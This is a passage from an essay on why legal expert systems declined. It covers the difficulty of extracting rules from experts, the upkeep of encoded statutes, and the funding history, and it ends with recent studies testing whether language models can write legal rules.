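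Ashley also notes that expert systems were still in wide use. His reasons therefore explain why researchers lost interest in the systems, and perhaps why the systems stayed in narrow fields. Some of the apparent decline was also a change of name. Leith recalls that by 2000 most people had given up the term "legal expert system" and lowered their expectations to a "decision support system".

### Would better handling of doubt have helped?

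The first reason is a fair criticism of certainty factors, but it can't explain why programs that didn't use them also fell out of favour. The nationality program prompted users for definite answers, and the Dutch housing system applied law that left no room for judgement. Incomplete information was a more general problem, as Prolog's treatment of missing facts showed.

By the 1990s researchers had better methods for both problems in the form of Bayesian networks and defeasible rules. Neither brought legal expert systems back into fashion, which suggests that unreliable techniques were not the main obstacle. Solving the first of Ashley's problems with these methods also tended to make the second worse, because experts had to supply a network's many probabilities or rank the defeasible rules.

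### Getting rules out of an expert

A legal expert usually worked with a knowledge engineer, who knew how to write rules but often knew little law. In a 1984 essay that Leith quotes, the AI researcher R. Davis called the work "a form of intellectual cloning". The engineers would debrief the experts and put what they learned into a program, which would make the expertise easy to copy and "essentially immortal".

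One debriefing was rarely enough. Suppose an expert on latent damage explains the six-year and three-year limits to an engineer but forgets the fifteen-year cut-off, because few of his clients run into it. They discover the mistake only when the program gives an owner a deadline that the expert knows is too late. The engineer adds the cut-off, but the program gets the next test case wrong too, because the builder deliberately hid the defect and the cut-off doesn't apply in such cases.

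These mistakes are easy to trace, but others are not. The expert may have explained the rule badly or hold inconsistent views about it. The engineer may have misunderstood the explanation or coded it incorrectly. The test case may lack a fact that the expert took for granted. Usually only the expert can recognize a wrong answer, so every round of testing takes up the expert's time, which the program was supposed to save.

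Susskind argued in his 1987 book that acquiring knowledge for an expert system should be easier in law than in other fields, because law's primary sources are already written down. He was right about statutes. A student translated most of the British Nationality Act into rules in two months. But a statute doesn't contain an expert's knowledge of how courts read it, which interviews with experts were meant to supply.

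Even turning a statute into rules by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) report in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that an experienced coder on a large project manages only four or five pages a day, and that burnout is a serious concern. At that rate, one person would need 120 to 150 working days to code the 600 pages of British supplementary benefit law. A law firm probably couldn't afford to build a program for all of contract law this way, and most of that law is in court decisions rather than statutes.

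Hiring more coders has limited benefit because different coders turn the same law into different rules. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders wrote rules for the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked independently, only about 3 percent of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common set of terms, between 26 and 53 percent matched, depending on which coders were compared. Some of the differences were only stylistic, but a project still can't simply divide a statute among three people and join the results. If one writes "customer" where another writes "consumer", the inference engine treats these as unrelated conditions.

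### Keeping up with the legislature

A finished rule base goes out of date when the law changes. Builders hoped to make updates easier through isomorphism, which means matching each piece of code to one piece of law. A programmer can then go straight from an amended section to the rule that needs changing, and a lawyer can check the rules against the statute section by section.

Routen and Bench-Capon show what happens without it, using the British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. A programmer might do the arithmetic in advance and write:

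```
P meets the age test if P is a man born before 5 July 1883
P meets the age test if P is a woman born before 5 July 1888
```

These rules are correct and run quickly. An isomorphic version keeps the two sections of the statute apart:

```
P meets the age test if P was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948

pensionable age is 65 for a man
pensionable age is 60 for a woman
```

If Parliament changes the definition of pensionable age, perhaps to make it the same for men and women, the programmer changes the last two lines and the pension rule updates automatically. In the first version, nothing in the code indicates that the dates of birth depend on the definition, so somebody has to remember to change them.

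Isomorphism is harder to achieve when a statute puts exceptions in a different place from the rule they qualify. Under section 79 of the Housing Act 1985, a tenancy is "secure", which gives the tenant extra rights, if the landlord and the tenant each meet a condition. The next subsection makes this rule subject to a schedule of exceptions and to several other sections. One exception is for long tenancies, so a Prolog programmer adds "and not a long tenancy" to the main rule and does the same for every other exception. The result may be logically correct, but it mixes material from many parts of the Act, and when the schedule is amended, the programmer has to search through the rule for section 79 to update it.

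A compromise is to add a single condition, that no exception in the schedule applies, and to write the exceptions as separate rules. Thomas Gordon disliked this because he wanted to represent the law, not the numbering of the statute. Routen and Bench-Capon accept the compromise as practical in many cases, but argue for going further and encoding the second subsection as a rule about other rules. The result then no longer runs as a simple logic program. On complicated statutes, builders had trouble writing code that both resembled the statute and ran directly in Prolog.

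These are good arguments about design, but nobody in this debate measured the cost of upkeep or named a system that closed because of it. Australian and Dutch agencies maintained their rule bases through years of amendments, which suggests that the cost was bearable for an organization handling many claims. It must have been harder to bear for a publisher selling a single program to solicitors. Ordinary software has the same difficulty. According to Heydari and Leowald, encoding French family benefits in Catala, a programming language for statutes, exposed a bug in the official software, which departed from the legislature's intent on fine distinctions that became visible only when somebody wrote out the rules formally.

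### Users, liability and public money

Besides his objections to logic, Leith has a social explanation. He thinks builders never found out what lawyers needed, and that public money and the legal theory of the time protected the builders from criticism. He was a party to this dispute, and he complains that funders supported only a technology he considered a failure. His account is valuable as testimony, but it needs corroboration.

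Leith cites Edward Shortliffe's conclusion that doctors didn't take up MYCIN largely because experts decide for themselves how to work and ignore a tool that doesn't help them directly. Leith sees the same mistake in CASE, the sentencing program for magistrates. A 1976 study of magistrates' courts had already suggested that technical law was not the hard part of a magistrate's job. Barristers told him much the same about their own work. A program that supplies more doctrine has little to offer one of them, who said that fancy arguments about promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can hold people to their promises, don't get you far "if the guy is lying", and that judges get tired of lawyers who turn up every day with five or six authorities.

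This criticism doesn't apply to every developer. Waterman and Peterson studied lawyers and insurance adjusters before they wrote the rules for LDS. But LDS was mainly a research model, so we can't tell from its history whether this kind of study would have attracted paying customers.

The history of Tessec, the Dutch welfare system, better supports a social explanation. Municipalities declined to use it but later adopted very similar systems. The technique had hardly changed, so something about the users or their employers probably made the difference. A social explanation is also consistent with the success of rule-based systems in government, where officials who apply benefit rules all day need a program that does this and may have no choice about using it.

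The evidence on liability is weaker. Leith says that fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from selling legal advice systems to the public, but he doesn't name a product that anyone withdrew. *Expert Systems*, an article in the journal MIS Quarterly, confirms that knowledge engineers, the experts they interviewed and the users could all face liability, for example for negligence or under the law on defective products. But it adds that many proponents may have been overlooking this danger, in which case fear of it can't have held them back much. Publishers and their lawyers may have been more cautious than researchers, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither offers evidence of this.

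According to Leith, many law teachers in the early 1980s worked part-time, did little research and accepted H. L. A. Hart's view that most law has a settled core. They encouraged computer scientists who wanted to encode that core. When law schools took more interest in how lawyers and courts behave in practice, the computer scientists lost this support. This explanation is plausible for the academic side of the field, but less so for Australian government departments, which did not need a law school's approval to buy software.

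Funding was another factor. In the 1970s a critical official review, the Lighthill report, led to deep cuts in British funding for AI. In the 1980s the government set up the Alvey Programme because it feared losing computing to the East, as it had lost shipbuilding. Leith puts the cost of the whole programme at £200 million of public money and almost as much again from industry, but doesn't say how much went to legal expert systems. The programme also funded subjects such as natural language processing and proofs that programs work correctly. He thinks researchers adapted their proposals to suit the funders, and that more useful work on legal search engines and citation systems stopped as a result.

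Generous funding explains the field's rise better than its fall. It can keep weak projects alive, and many of them will end when it does, but it doesn't make good projects weak. This explanation also applies only to Britain. Leith adds that Kowalski conceded in 2001 that logic programming had failed to convince programmers to give up conventional languages. That was an ambition for computing in general, and failing to achieve it is little evidence of whether rules are a good way to process benefit claims. SoftLaw sold rule-based systems to governments even though programmers kept using conventional languages.

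### In defence of encoded expertise

Susskind anticipated some of these difficulties. In 1987 he described tools that required lawyers to learn a programming language as "no more than a hindrance". He wanted researchers to develop a shell for law, a ready-made inference engine and user interface to which a legal expert could add rules without a programmer's help. This would have shortened the interviews considerably, because experts would not have had to explain legal concepts such as limitation periods to an engineer. SoftLaw's controlled form of English was a step in that direction.

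He also thought that imperfect systems built by careful people were better than giving up the research. The advertisement for the program he wrote with Phillip Capper made stronger claims. It described legal expertise as a "valuable and scarce resource" and expert systems as set "to become a vital element in legal practice". That forecast was wrong for most lawyers in private practice. But the claim about expertise, which was the reason for building the systems, still holds. If expertise is scarce, a program that captures even a small part of it can be worth the interviews needed to build it.

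In *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, Trevor Bench-Capon defends the old approach against the method that replaced it in much of AI, which is to train programs on large amounts of data. He discusses a program by Aletras and colleagues that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. It was right 79 percent of the time, but its only explanation was a list of the words that counted most, which no lawyer could build an argument on. One such list included "court", "applicant", "January" and "September".

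He has two further objections that do not depend on how well a program explains itself. First, training relies on past decisions, but a court deciding a new case may change the rule, and its decision is correct by definition unless a higher court reverses it. Second, many past decisions may be wrong. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2004 that the error rate for Disability Living Allowance, a benefit for disabled people, was 50 percent. A program trained on those files would learn the mistakes along with the law, unlike one with rules from the statute and the leading cases, although that program might contain mistakes of its own.

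Bench-Capon also claims that encoded expertise predicts cases better, often with more than 90 percent accuracy. This comparison is less convincing because in one of his examples, the issue-based prediction of trade secret cases, people had already read the opinions and picked out the factors, while the human rights program had to work from the text. His argument about data quality seems much stronger, because it applies to the routine claims that governments most want to automate. None of this makes the rules cheaper to write, and he accepts that somebody has to pay the experts.

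### Can language models write the rules?

Ashley's third reason was sound in 2017, but it needs testing again now that language models can read a statute and write code. Horner and colleagues gave several models short passages from the complaint-handling provisions of an Australian telecommunications code. The models had to turn each passage into defeasible rules that marked what a phone company must, may or must not do. The researchers then compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written by hand.

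One of the best results came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on similar passages. It wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them fully matched rules among the experts' 52, but it missed the other 16. Giving the models everything at once didn't help much, because they merged provisions that should have stayed separate.

The errors were mostly of kinds that a human coder might make:

- One output listed the circumstances in which a company may close a complaint, but left out the general rule that it must not close one.
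- Some rules joined conditions with "and" where the code meant "or".
- Some rules had too many conditions, or too few.
- One provision lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable condition for this but did not use it again when they encoded those clauses, so nothing in the rule base could establish it.

The score also slightly understates the models' performance. One clause protects both consumers who are unhappy with how long a complaint is taking and those who ask for urgent treatment. The experts' rules left out the second group, so models that correctly included it lost marks.

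*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more worrying kind of error. It describes using a model from January 2024 to translate four sentences into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but were wrong. One rule concerned a satellite and the International Space Station, but the code measured distance only along the Earth's surface, so two points separated by 400 kilometres of altitude counted as zero metres apart. In a warm-up exercise, the model's code had called a function that didn't exist, which was much less dangerous because the program failed at once. The article recommends that models propose the code and people check it against test cases with known answers.

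The fact that code runs may be poor evidence that it translates a legal problem correctly. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models write legal problems as input for a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formal conditions. After a repair step, all of Claude's code was valid, but it still led to the wrong classification in 25.5 percent of cases.

The most favourable legal result is in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which used 225 scenarios based on two sets of UK immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. When leading models applied the rules directly, they got all 43 scenarios about proof of English right but did badly on chains of exceptions like the one about minors and necessaries. But when models wrote the rules down once and a solver applied them, the answers matched the benchmark in all 225 scenarios, each in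 less than a millisecond.

This is a striking result for the old design, which keeps its rule base and inference engine but uses a language model in place of the knowledge engineer. However, the benchmark's answers came from formal rules that the researchers had prepared, so full agreement means that the two encodings gave the same results, not that a court would accept either. Two of the four texts were also invented for the test, and real statutes are messier.

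The legal studies probably understate what current models can do, since several tested models from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested newer models on a similar task in mathematics, translating textbook statements into the formal language Lean. A review of the translations that Lean accepted as valid code found errors in 0.5 percent of GPT-6 Astra's and 1.4 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the translations that passed the review, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, these rates are far below those in the legal studies. The remaining errors could still be hard to see. In one of Claude Opus 5.5's translations, Lean applied a different multiplication from the one needed, which turned a true statement about algebra into a false one.

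Ashley's third reason therefore no longer holds in its original form. Language models can extract usable rules from a self-contained text, and a model that read the Latent Damage Act would find the fifteen-year cut-off without interviewing anybody. Much of the expert's work has moved from writing rules to checking them, which is quicker but needs the same knowledge. Unlike most mathematical statements, a statute often has no agreed meaning to check against. Horner and colleagues point out that only the courts can give an authoritative reading, and only of provisions that somebody has litigated. For other provisions, the person checking the code has to decide what the right answer is.
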